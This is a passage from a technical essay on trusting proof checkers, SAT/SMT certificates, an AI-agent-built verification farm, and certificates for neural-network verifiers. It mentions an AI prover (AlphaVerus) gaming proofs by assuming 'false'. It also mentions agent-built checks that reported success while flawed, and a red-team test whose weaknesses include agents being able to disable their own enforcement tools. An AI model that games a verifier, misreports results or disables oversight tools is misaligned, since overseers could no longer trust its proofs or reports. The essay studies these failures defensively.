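Writing a checker in another programming language mostly protects against faults below the logic. Nanoda was not affected by the memory error in the table because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. The same release replaced an old version of GMP, a library for large-number arithmetic, whose bugs could make Lean accept false results. A checker that doesn't use GMP would catch these. But a programmer or an AI agent can still misunderstand the same rule when working in a different language.

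A different author is more likely to interpret a rule differently, provided they don't copy the official code. Writing and maintaining a whole second checker used to be a lot of work. AI agents have made the writing much easier, but maintenance still matters, as the old nanoda showed. Extra checkers also reject some valid proofs. Lean4lean failed to accept seven of the arena's 150 valid proofs, and somebody has to investigate each case before they can trust or dismiss the result.

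A checker based on a different logic would give the most protection. If the prover also has to prove the theorem in Isabelle, it can't reuse a malformed Lean expression, so getting a false theorem accepted would take a separate bug in a system with different rules. But even an honest prover has to write a second proof, which for Fermat's Last Theorem could mean millions more lines. People then have to confirm that both systems state the same theorem, as they did for the two parts of Flyspeck. This may be worth the effort for a short theorem that protects something valuable, but hardly for every lemma in a large library.

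Using models from several AI companies costs less. Checkers written by these models may add little diversity, since agents from five vendors still failed together on the radar problem. The models seem more useful as attackers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI both found kernel bugs in 2026, and an attacker needs to find only one bug that the others missed. Developers can turn each bug into a test, and users who kept the exported proofs can recheck them with the repaired checkers.

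## Using solvers without trusting them

A kernel checks only the finished proof, so whoever writes the proof can use any program to find it. For calculations, the obvious choice is a computer algebra system such as Maple or Mathematica, which factorises, integrates and solves equations symbolically. These systems make mistakes. Harrison (1994), in *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems*, gives an example in which Maple returns 0 for the integral of $\sqrt{x^2}$ from −1 to 1, although the right answer is 1. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk got both 0.41 and 1.97 from Maple for another integral, and only the second is right. Davenport (2024), in *Towards Verified Polynomial Factorisation*, calls proving a whole system correct "probably impossible", because computer algebra programs have tens of millions of lines, some of them 40 or more years old.

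### Letting Maple find the answer

Harrison and Théry (1998), in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, connected Maple to HOL, an older relative of HOL Light, and separated finding an answer from checking it. A HOL user can accept Maple's answer outright, accept it but tag the theorem as dependent on Maple, or have HOL prove the answer correct. The last option, called *skeptical integration*, keeps Maple out of the trusted base.

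Harrison illustrates it with the integral of $\sin^3 u$ from 0 to $t$. Maple returns

$$F(t) = -\tfrac13 \sin^2 t\,\cos t - \tfrac23\cos t + \tfrac23.$$

Finding an integral takes ingenuity, but differentiation follows fixed rules, so HOL differentiates $F$ and gets

$$F'(t) = -\tfrac13\left(2\sin t\cos^2 t - \sin^3 t\right) + \tfrac23\sin t.$$

This should equal $\sin^3 t$, but neither HOL nor Maple could simplify it that far. Harrison therefore wrote $x$ for $\sin t$ and $y$ for $\cos t$, and had Maple factorise the difference:

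$$-\tfrac13(2xy^2 - x^3) + \tfrac23 x - x^3 = -\tfrac23\,x\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1).$$

HOL can confirm this by multiplying out the right-hand side. The last factor is zero because $\sin^2 t + \cos^2 t = 1$, so $F'(t) = \sin^3 t$. Since $F(0) = 0$, the fundamental theorem of calculus shows that $F(t)$ is the integral. Maple supplied two answers, and a wrong one would only have made HOL's check fail.

The method works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with integrals, factorisations and solutions of equations. It doesn't work so well for claims that something doesn't exist. If Maple returns two solutions to an equation, HOL can check each one by substitution, but this doesn't show that there is no third.

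Users don't always want to check a solver's answer. Lewis (2021) describes a link between Lean and Mathematica that lets users verify Mathematica's answer, trust it without verification, or use it only as information that never enters the proof. He expects some mathematicians to find easy access to Mathematica worth the loss of trust.

### Why "unsatisfiable" is the hard answer

SAT solvers have the same difficulty with nonexistence, because an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no values to substitute into the formula. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) explain in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* that computer scientists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof. Solvers therefore record a proof of whatever length the search needed.

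The usual record is a *clausal proof*. A *clause* is a list of variables or negated variables joined by "or", and a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Take these four, where $\neg$ means "not":

$$(1)\ x \vee y \qquad (2)\ x \vee \neg y \qquad (3)\ \neg x \vee y \qquad (4)\ \neg x \vee \neg y.$$

A clausal proof adds clauses that follow from the earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check a new clause, the checker assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction. Whenever an old clause has only one possibility left, that possibility must be true. This is called *unit propagation*. The proof for the four clauses has two steps:

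| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $x$ | 1, 2 | assumes $\neg x$; clause 1 forces $y$; clause 2 is now false |
| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 | clause 5 forces $x$; clause 3 forces $y$; clause 4 is now false |

In the common format DRAT, the proof file would contain only the new clauses. The checker would have to search for the old clauses it needs, and one step of a large proof can take thousands of propagations. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT, which lists those old clauses as hints. With $x$ as variable 1, $y$ as variable 2 and a zero after each list, step 5 becomes `5 1 0 1 2 0`. The checker looks up clauses 1 and 2 in that order and rejects the step if they don't lead to a contradiction.

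Most solvers produced only DRAT at the time, so an untrusted program called drat-trim searched for the hints and wrote the LRAT file. A verified checker then read that file. The researchers built one checker in Coq and another in ACL2, and proved that each accepts only proofs of unsatisfiable formulas. Drat-trim could have bugs or be given an incorrect proof without making either checker accept a false claim of unsatisfiability.

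In an earlier experiment, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues tested GRIT, the predecessor of LRAT, on 280 proofs for formulas from solver competitions. An unverified checker written in C took 14 minutes with hints, whereas drat-trim took over 30 hours on the same proofs without them. The 14 minutes exclude the time drat-trim took to find the hints, so most of the saving came from moving the search out of the checker. Finding the hints and then checking the proofs with a verified checker took 2.8 times as long as running drat-trim alone, and 20 of the 280 proofs timed out. Replacing the verified checker's set implementation with OCaml's removed the timeouts and reduced the overhead to 75%, but users then also had to trust OCaml's set library.

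### Two hundred terabytes

Clausal proofs became famous through a problem about *Pythagorean triples*, whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A computer can check a division of the first 7,824 numbers in about a second, but checking the proof that no division works up to 7,825 took about 16,000 processor-hours.

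They gave each number $i$ a variable $x_i$, which is true if $i$ is in the first group, and wrote two clauses for every triple:

$$(x_a \vee x_b \vee x_c) \quad\text{and}\quad (\neg x_a \vee \neg x_b \vee \neg x_c).$$

Because the two groups are interchangeable, they also put 2,520 into the first group to save work. The original clauses don't imply this choice, but it can't remove the last solution. DRAT allows such steps under a condition called RAT ("resolution asymmetric tautology"). When a proof adds a clause $C$ that contains $x$, the checker must confirm by unit propagation that, for every old clause $D$ that contains $\neg x$, either $C$ or the rest of $D$ is true. If a solution of the old clauses makes $C$ false, changing $x$ to true makes $C$ true, and every such $D$ still has something else true in it. The formula therefore keeps a solution if it had one.

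The solver split the problem into a million cases and took about 35,000 processor-hours. The DRAT proofs filled almost 200 terabytes. Even after compression they took up 14 terabytes, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 processor-hours.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later regenerated the proofs with hints, which filled 389 terabytes, and confirmed all million cases with their verified checker in 2,608 days of computing time, using at most 67 MB of memory. GRIT couldn't express the RAT steps used to prepare the formula, so that part went unchecked until LRAT was available. The ACL2 checker then accepted the 68,667 clauses in that part in under 9 seconds, and the Coq checker took about eight and a half minutes. The trusted base still includes the 19-line C program that wrote the original clauses, because none of the checkers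 can check that those clauses describe Pythagorean triples.

### Proofs from SMT solvers

An SMT solver needs a longer certificate than a SAT solver because the certificate has to justify more kinds of steps. The SMT solver uses a SAT solver for the logical structure and adds facts about numbers and other data, for instance that $x > 0$ and $x < 0$ can't both be true. It also rewrites the formula before it starts, and it replaces statements about all values with particular cases. The certificate has to justify each of these steps.

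Isabelle's tool Sledgehammer avoids most of the problem. It sends a goal to external provers together with many theorems from the library. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer identifies the few theorems that were enough, and Isabelle's own tactics try to prove the goal using only those. The external provers stay outside the trusted base, but the tactics sometimes fail on goals that an external prover has proved.

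Other tools use more of the solver's proof. Lean-smt replays proofs from the solver cvc5 in Lean, and SMTCoq runs a checker that its developers proved correct in Coq. For claims about fixed-width numbers, Lean's `bv_decide` translates the goal into a SAT problem and runs a verified LRAT checker on the solver's certificate. The checker runs as compiled code, so users also have to trust Lean's compiler. Carcara runs outside any proof assistant and checks proofs in the Alethe format. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) notes that Carcara itself is unverified and skips some steps, and that lean-smt covers only part of what cvc5 does. Missing coverage is harmless if the checker rejects every step it can't confirm, but a skipped step leaves the solver in the trusted base.

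### Philipp's verification farm

Tobias Philipp, who works at the German company secunet, wanted to remove the solver from Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verus turns each program and its specification into SMT queries and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. Users therefore trust both the translation and z3, which has had dozens of soundness bugs. An AI prover can also cheat without finding a bug in either. The model in an earlier system, AlphaVerus, learned to insert the assumption "false", from which anything can be proved.

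In Philipp's study, published in November 2026, AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every definition, proof and line of code. Philipp decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the code or the proofs. For nearly every certificate format, the agents produced two checkers. They verified the first in Isabelle, which then generated the program. They wrote the second in Rust for speed and verified it with Verus against a specification that copies the Isabelle definitions line by line. After reviewing the specifications, Philipp froze them, and a program blocked the agents working on the checkers from changing them.

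The agents also modified z3 to write certificates. Logical steps have hints like those in LRAT, and steps about arithmetic have numbers that make them easy to check. Suppose the solver claims that $x \ge y + 1$ and $2y \ge 2x$ can't both hold. The certificate lists the multipliers 2 and 1. The checker doubles the first inequality, adds the second, and gets

$$2x + 2y \ge 2y + 2 + 2x, \quad\text{so}\quad 0 \ge 2.$$

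If z3 can't justify a step, it writes an explicit hole. The checker always rejects a hole, but it ignores any step that the final contradiction doesn't depend on.

Verus uses z3 to verify the Rust checkers, so a bug in z3 could have made Verus accept an incorrect checker. So the agents also ran the certificates for Verus's z3 queries through the Isabelle checkers, which don't depend on z3 or Verus. They also used translation validation, which checks each output of a translator instead of proving the translator correct. For every query, a separate program recomputed the last stage of Verus's translation and compared the result with the text z3 had received.

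This translation check failed four of the six reviews it went through before Philipp froze its specification, despite reporting full success each time. In the fourth review, an agent wrote a symbol name that two of the trusted programs split up differently, so a false query counted as both correctly translated and certified. After the repair, Philipp compared the two programs on two million random or altered inputs and found no further disagreement.

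### Coverage and cost

The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710. The other 16 involved fixed-width numbers and were checked in the one format that has only one checker.

Philipp also covered *answer-set programming*, in which people describe a problem with rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that fit them. Security analysts can use it to show that no attack on a protocol exists, or that one set of defences is the cheapest. Like "unsatisfiable", these answers come with nothing to inspect. The agents changed the solver clingo to write certificates, and both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 runs. In 322 further runs, clingo wrote no proof because the format didn't support the chosen options.

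Checking all the Verus queries took 1,345 seconds, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus itself took. But the ratio varies a lot between packages. For the answer-set checker, verification took 75 seconds and checking took 545, while for the SMT checker, verification took 1,291 seconds and checking took 743. A developer should probably not expect the overall ratio for a new program.

Philipp's Rust LRAT checker was about as fast as lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker, and took 38% as long when it used eight threads. It was also about eight times as fast as the verified checker cake_lpr. However, cake_lpr's guarantee extends to its machine code, while Philipp's checker relies on the ordinary Rust compiler.

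### Trust manifests

Each of Philipp's results comes with a trust manifest, which lists every place where someone told Isabelle or Verus to accept a claim without proof, every trusted program that reads input or prints a result, and every tool whose output goes unchecked. Each entry needs a justification. A separate tool searches the code for unproved claims and stops if it finds one that isn't on the list. Cryspen's build of libcrux did not compare the unproved claims in its code with such a list.

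Philipp also counted the trusted code, in lines that aren't blank:

| Format | Isabelle specification | Rust copy of it | Isabelle-side parsers and drivers | Rust parser | Rust input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRAT | 26 | 276 | 324 | verified | 434 |
| SMT | 489 | 1,111 | 1,515 | 1,659 | 381 |
| Answer sets | 150 | 1,151 | 2,405 | verified | 335 |
| Fixed-width and floating-point numbers | 895 | none | 858 | none | none |
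| Verus translation | 986 | none | 547 | none | none |
| **Total** | **2,546** | **2,538** | **5,649** | **1,659** | **1,150** |

The tools that enforce the process add 1,357 lines, for a total of about 14,900. A person has to review about 5,100 of these, which are the specifications and their copies. The other 9,800 are trusted code that no human has reviewed, and Philipp relies on tests and second implementations to find mistakes there. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The trusted total leaves out Isabelle's kernel, the compilers and the earlier stages of Verus, which are much larger.

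In an early version, the proof covered the checker's decision but not the small trusted parts that printed it. When Philipp's tests swapped the program's two endings, Verus still verified the program, which now printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover which ending the program reaches, and the manifest records a fingerprint of the code that prints the words.

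### Attacking the farm

Philipp tested whether someone could get a false claim accepted. He first asked AI agents to attack the system on their own, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. He then used a fixed list of planted defects. The agent coordinating the work had written most of them.

The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, and the translation check caught every altered query. The tools around them had six gaps. Some tools detected only certain ways of changing a protected file or hiding an unproved claim. Nothing detected tests that could never fail, and no rule required anyone to run the translation check. Another gap let an attacker change the printed verdict without changing the decision. After repairs, the tools stopped every attack on the list, but Philipp had designed the repairs for that list, so a new attack might still work. The tools also run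 under the same user account as the agents, so a determined agent could probably disable them.

A manifest is only as reliable as the tool that compares it with the code. Nobody outside the agents' environment signs Philipp's manifests yet, so a recipient can't confirm that a manifest belongs to a particular program.

### Bugs in other checkers and solvers

During this work, Philipp found soundness bugs in three proof checkers and five solvers. The LRAT checker supplied with drat-trim accepted an empty clause with no hints, and so certified a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. Drat-trim itself read numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it treated variable 010 as variable 8 and reported a contradiction between two unrelated clauses. Lrat-trim accepted a hint that pointed to a clause such as $x \vee \neg x$, which is always true and so cannot force a value for any variable.

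Z3 gave wrong answers for some problems about finite sets. Clasp, the search engine inside clingo, reported that a program with two solutions had none, and in another case it reported a suboptimal solution as optimal. Philipp reported most of the bugs on 18 November. Three days later, clasp's maintainers had fixed both bugs he reported to them, and z3's maintainers had closed all three of his reports, two of them with a fix. None of the bugs affected the queries he had certified.

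### A valid proof of the wrong problem

The SMT solver Sundance had a different kind of fault. SMT files can contain temporary assumptions, which begin after a `push` command and end at the matching `pop`. Philipp's test file temporarily assumed $x = 1$, dropped that assumption, and then assumed $x = 2$. The remaining problem is satisfiable. Sundance ignored `push` and `pop`, kept both assumptions, and reported "unsatisfiable" with a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, since no number equals both 1 and 2, but the proof was for a different problem from the one in the file.

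To prevent this, a checker has to bind the certificate to its input. Philipp's SMT checkers read the original file and work out which assumptions are in force at the query. They certify the answer only if every assumption used to derive the contradiction is in force. Otherwise, they report that the proof refutes only the assumptions it lists, which never counts as certified. The parser therefore becomes part of the trusted base, which is why parsers take up so much of Philipp's table.

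Even the simplest checkers need protection against proofs about the wrong formula. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues printed a complete GRIT checker in 25 lines of Python. A GRIT file includes a copy of the original clauses, but the program never compares them with the user's formula, so it would accept a valid proof about clauses that someone made up. Their verified checker makes this comparison, and LRAT removes the need for it by taking the original clauses directly from the formula file.

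### How far the results extend

Philipp is the study's only author, and he tested the system mostly on his own code. Of the 3,726 Verus queries, 3,533 came from the three Rust checkers. The other 193 came from 17 small examples, nine from a tutorial of his and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features. The full coverage shows that the format handles the code he built it for. Other Verus programs may use features that the checkers don't support, such as strings, and the checkers would not certify those queries.

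The first stages of Verus's translation also remain trusted. Philipp knows of three bugs there that let Verus verify a false statement about an ordinary program. In each case, Verus generates a query that really is unsatisfiable, so the system certifies it. His checkers don't use the affected features.

All the agents used models from one family, usually the same model. This matters little for proofs, because Isabelle and Verus check them by different means. It matters more for the parsers and the reviews, where two agents could misread a rule in the same way. Philipp suggests using a different company's model for one agent in each pair. That should help, but judging by the radar experiment, it probably won't make the agents' errors independent.

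## Checkable certificates for neural network verification

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces a forbidden output. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer of "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists, needs a certificate, as it does with SAT and SMT solvers.

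The annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, checks counterexamples but doesn't require evidence when a tool reports that none exists. In the 2026 competition, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers ran every submitted counterexample through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. But the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so a tool that wrongly reported "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists, usually lost points only if another tool found a valid counterexample.

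A last-minute bug in the tool Agate corrupted its counterexamples. The competition organisers' check caught them, and Agate finished last of 13. Another tool, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs and reports "unsatisfiable" if the extremes it finds stay clear of the forbidden set. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The rules gave such an unproven answer the same 10 points as a proof unless somebody refuted it.

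### A certificate for one ReLU unit

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, one ReLU unit $h$ and an output $y$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \qquad y = h - x.$$

To prove that $y$ is always below 0.5, the verifier assumes $y \ge 0.5$ and splits the problem into two cases. If the unit is active, then $h = 2x-1$ and $y = x-1$, so $y \ge 0.5$ would require $x \ge 1.5$, but $x$ is at most 1. If the unit is inactive, then $h = 0$ and $y = -x$, so $y \ge 0.5$ would require a negative $x$, which is also out of range.

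The certificate is a small tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf lists some inequalities and a multiplier for each:

| Source of the inequality | Active leaf | Inactive leaf | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| input region | $x \le 1$ | $-x \le 0$ | 1 |
| ReLU unit | $h - 2x \le -1$ | $h \le 0$ | 1 |
| output layer | $y - h + x \le 0$ | $y - h + x \le 0$ | 1 |
| negated claim | $-y \le -\tfrac12$ | $-y \le -\tfrac12$ | 1 |
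| **Weighted sum** | $0 \le -\tfrac12$ | $0 \le -\tfrac12$ | |

In both columns the variables cancel and leave a false statement, so no values of $x$, $h$ and $y$ satisfy all four inequalities. The multipliers are all 1 here, but in larger proofs they are usually fractions.

*Farkas' lemma* guarantees that this method always works for linear inequalities. Write the inequalities of a leaf as $Av \le b$, where $v$ is the list of variables. They have no solution exactly when there is a list of multipliers $\lambda$ with

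$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^{\mathsf T} A = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda^{\mathsf T} b < 0.$$

A checker relies only on the easily proved half of the lemma, that suitable multipliers show a leaf to be unsolvable. If some $v$ satisfied $Av \le b$, then $0 = \lambda^{\mathsf T} A v \le \lambda^{\mathsf T} b < 0$, which is impossible. The other half, that such multipliers exist for every unsolvable leaf, matters to the verifier that has to find them.

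To accept the whole tree, a checker has to confirm that:

- every inequality in a leaf comes from the network, the region, the negated claim or a split above that leaf;
- the two branches of each split are the active and inactive cases of the same unit;
- no multiplier of an inequality is negative;
- the variables cancel exactly;
- the number left on the right is below zero.

Without the check on the branches, a prover could submit the active case twice and ignore every input below one half. Without the check on signs, the prover could multiply $x \le 1$ by −1 and get $-x \le -1$, which is false for most of the region. The cancellation has to be exact because a checker that rounds would have to accept small leftover coefficients, which can eliminate the contradiction when multiplied by a large variable.

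*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) therefore has the solver export its multipliers as fractions, whatever arithmetic it used to find them. If a leaf with $d$ variables has no solution, it has a certificate with at most $d+1$ nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities the verifier has collected. The leaves above have three variables and four multipliers, so they reach this limit.

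### Avoiding the split with a larger checker

The same claim has a proof without any cases. Over the region, $2x-1$ lies between −1 and 1. On a graph, the ReLU function over that range is flat up to 0 and then rises, and it never goes above the straight line joining its two ends. More generally, if $s$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) \le \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}.$$

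With $s = 2x-1$, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, this gives $h \le x$. Adding $h - x \le 0$, $y - h + x \le 0$ and $-y \le -\tfrac12$ gives $0 \le -\tfrac12$ again. The certificate now has one leaf and three multipliers, plus one multiplier for each of the bounds $l$ and $u$, which both follow from doubling a bound on $x$.

In return, the checker needs code for the straight-line rule, and it must confirm $l$ and $u$ before using them. If it accepted $l = -\tfrac12$ without a proof, the rule would give $h \le -\tfrac13$ at $x = 0$, where $h$ is actually 0. This false bound would rule out the input $x = 0$, so the checker would accept any claim about it.

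The extra code is worthwhile for larger networks because it can avoid many splits. Proving the bound of 1 for the two-unit network that outputs the absolute value of $x$ took two cases. The straight-line rule bounds the units by $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1, so it proves the same bound without a split.

But the rule also discards information. If two identical copies of $h$ enter the output as $h_1 - h_2$, the result is always 0, yet at $x = \tfrac12$ the rule allows $h_1$ to be as high as $\tfrac12$ while $h_2$ is 0. Proving that the difference stays below 0.1 would require a split or another rule about identical units.

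Gokavarapu's certificates support both methods. Besides refuting a leaf, they can prove a new inequality $c^{\mathsf T} v \le \tau$ with nonnegative multipliers $\lambda$ that satisfy $\lambda^{\mathsf T} A = c^{\mathsf T}$ and $\lambda^{\mathsf T} b \le \tau$. A verifier can use such proofs to justify bounds like $l$ and $u$. A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), adds rules for combining results from different branches and sketches how to test the method on competition problems. Gokavarapu gives proofs and small examples that show what a checker should test, but reports no measurements, including of checking time.

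### Marabou's proofs

Omri Isac, Guy Katz and two colleagues built the first version of checkable certificates that worked with a real verifier (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). They added the certificates to Marabou, which splits a verification problem into cases and solves the linear problem in each one.

Marabou stores a problem as equations with a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so its certificates are shorter than the table above. A leaf needs only one multiplier per equation, of either sign, and the checker fills in the bounds itself. In the inactive leaf of the small network, the output equation is $h - x - y = 0$, with $h$ fixed at 0, $x$ at least 0 and $y$ at least ½. So $h - x - y$ is at most $0 - 0 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac12$ and can't equal 0. The single multiplier 1 therefore proves that the leaf has no solution.

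The certificates also include *lemmas*, which are tighter bounds that Marabou learned during its search. For example, if $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ and $f$ is at most 5, then $b$ is at most 5, even if its previous upper bound was 7. Each lemma has its own multipliers to prove the bound it starts from, and the checker has a rule for the step through the ReLU. Lemmas can make up most of a large proof.

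The 2022 tests covered 113 queries that Marabou had found unsatisfiable. Some of its certificates were wrong, probably because of rounding, although the answers were right. Marabou also simplified each problem before recording the proof. An error in this step could lead to a valid proof of the wrong problem, as happened with the SMT solver Sundance. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a later overview of the tool, reports that proofs were still optional and worked with only some of its features.

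### A verified checker in Imandra

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover whose programs use a subset of OCaml. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length. It can also prove theorems about the program it runs, so the researchers didn't have to maintain a separate model that matched the program.

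The checker works through the tree from the root. At each split, it confirms that the two children describe the active and inactive cases of one unit, checks the lemmas for each child, updates the bounds and continues downward. At each leaf, it uses Marabou's multipliers to form two sums, $I$ and $C$. $I$ combines the equations using multipliers of any sign, and $C$ combines the inequalities, written as $q \ge 0$, using nonnegative multipliers. Any solution of the leaf would make $I$ zero and $C$ at least zero. If $I + C$ simplifies to a negative constant, no solution can exist, and the checker accepts the leaf.

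Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that this test is sound for leaves and for the bounds that lemmas start from. They also proved several properties of the tree, including some facts about splits, but had not yet proved the overall theorem that a query is unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts its tree. The word "certified" in their title therefore applies only to the core of the checker. They found that the checker scaled less well than the C++ version, and they expect better data structures to help.

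The Imandra checker also receives the equations and bounds from Marabou. It can establish that those equations have no solution, but not that they describe the network in the user's file. Philipp fixed the corresponding problem for SMT solvers by having the checker read the original file. Doing the same here would add a network parser to the trusted base.

### Making the proofs smaller

Marabou records every lemma it learns, including those it never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes the unnecessary ones. When Marabou closes a leaf, the program looks up which bounds the leaf's multipliers use, which lemmas supplied those bounds, and which earlier lemmas those relied on. It can delete the other lemmas once Marabou has finished with that part of the tree.

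The program also looks for lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. At the active leaf of the small network, the final sum is −½. Suppose the bound $x \le 1$ had come from a lemma and the original bound was $x \le 1.4$. With the original bound, the sum would be −0.1, which is still negative, so the program could drop the lemma. It tries the lemmas with the smallest effect first, which removes as many as possible from each step.

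Isac and colleagues tested this on six sets of networks. The table gives averages before and after, using the version that drops small contributions first. A proof's size is its number of leaves and lemmas.

| Networks | Units in each | Proof size | Verification (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66.4 → 7.8 |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
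| Cersyve (control systems) | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,853 | 60.9 → 59.7 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |

These proofs are large for such small networks. In the encoding Isac and colleagues describe, an ACAS Xu network has about 600 equations, and each leaf or lemma has a multiplier for every equation. An average proof before minimisation would therefore contain around 180 million numbers if Marabou stored all the zeros. Without minimisation, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries exceeded the 16 GB memory limit.

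Deleting unused lemmas alone prevented all 57 memory failures, although 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit. Marabou proved 107 ACAS Xu queries unsatisfiable, up from 82. The faster checking helped most on CORA because checking had taken longer than verification there. Even with the best method, Marabou failed to finish 67 of the 189 CORA queries within five hours.

The checking times come from Marabou's own C++ checker, which uses rounded arithmetic. They don't show how long the Imandra checker would take on the same proofs, which matters more to anyone who wants to remove Marabou from the trusted base.

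### The verifiers people use in 2026

The top five tools in the 2026 competition were, in order, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and NNV. Marabou did not take part. Ladner and colleagues reproduce each team's description of its tool, and none of the 13 mentions certificates. Some of these tools may be able to produce certificates, but the competition gave their developers no reason to do so.

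Certificates also cover only a small part of the competition's problems. Isac and colleagues tested four sets of competition problems, which they say were all that the proof-producing Marabou could reasonably handle, and they used only one network from the CORA set. All four sets are still in the competition's main track, which now has 24. The CORA network has about 575,000 weights, while the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million, or 240 times as many. The competition allowed an average of 30 seconds for a CORA query, while the certificate tests allowed five hours for each part of a query.

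The leading tools get much of their speed from methods that Marabou's certificates don't cover. α,β-CROWN computes a linear lower bound for the network's output over a region, using lines like the one that gave $h \le x$. If the bound is too weak, the tool divides the region into subregions and tries again on each. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of these subregions at once on a graphics processor.

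In principle, each subregion could come with a small certificate that lists the lines the verifier chose. For a network with 1,750 units and 50,000 subregions, storing one number per unit for each subregion would take 87.5 million numbers, which fit easily on a disk. Checking them in exact arithmetic would be slower than computing on the graphics processor, which rounds every result to a fixed length. The exact product of two 24-digit binary numbers can have 48 digits, and the numbers get longer with each layer.

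Researchers are also trying to shorten proofs by simplifying the network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a work in progress, proposes a proof in two parts. One shows that a smaller network has the desired property, and the other shows that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. Existing proof-producing tools support only direct proofs about the original network.

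Certificates may also speed up the verifier. *PICID* (2025) uses the multipliers from a closed leaf to work out which case splits caused the contradiction, so that the verifier can skip other branches with the same combination of splits. If this saves enough time, developers will have a reason to produce proofs even when nobody checks them.

Vibecheck, which came second, makes the lack of certificates more worrying. Its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months, mostly with Opus 4.8, and they call the program "vibe-coded". Its competition result is good evidence that it is fast and that other tools' results rarely exposed an error in its answers. But to support a safety claim, users would need either a certificate for each answer or a proof that the program is correct, and the developers describe neither.

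### Proving the verifier instead

Proving the verifier correct once would remove the need for a certificate with every answer. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers this close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a large library that runs on several platforms. AI agents have since made long proofs much easier to produce, as Keel and Philipp's checkers show, so this judgement may be too pessimistic for a verifier designed to be proved correct. It still seems right for α,β-CROWN, because a proof about the running program would also need accurate models of the machine-learning library PyTorch and the software on the graphics processor.

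*TorchLean* (2026) starts with a smaller verifier. It defines a network in Lean as a graph of operations, and the programs that run and verify the network both use this definition. It also proves the soundness of *interval bound propagation*, the method that bounded each unit of the absolute-value network separately. The proof shows that each operation preserves correct bounds, then extends this result to the whole graph.

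For the small network, interval bounds put $h$ between 0 and 1. They ignore that $h$ and $x$ rise together, so they only put $y$ between −1 and 1, which doesn't prove that $y$ is below 0.5. Splitting the input region at ½ and ¾ gives upper bounds on $y$ of 0, 0 and ¼ for the three parts, which proves it. Networks with hundreds of inputs would need far too many parts.

TorchLean includes linear bounds like those of α,β-CROWN and can also accept results from outside solvers. Lean recomputes the necessary steps and rejects bounds that don't match. This combination seems more promising than either method alone, because developers prove the simple, stable rules once and leave the search to fast programs that change every year. A verified verifier has to be proved again after each optimisation, while a certificate checker changes only when the solvers start using a new kind of step.

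### What a certificate leaves trusted

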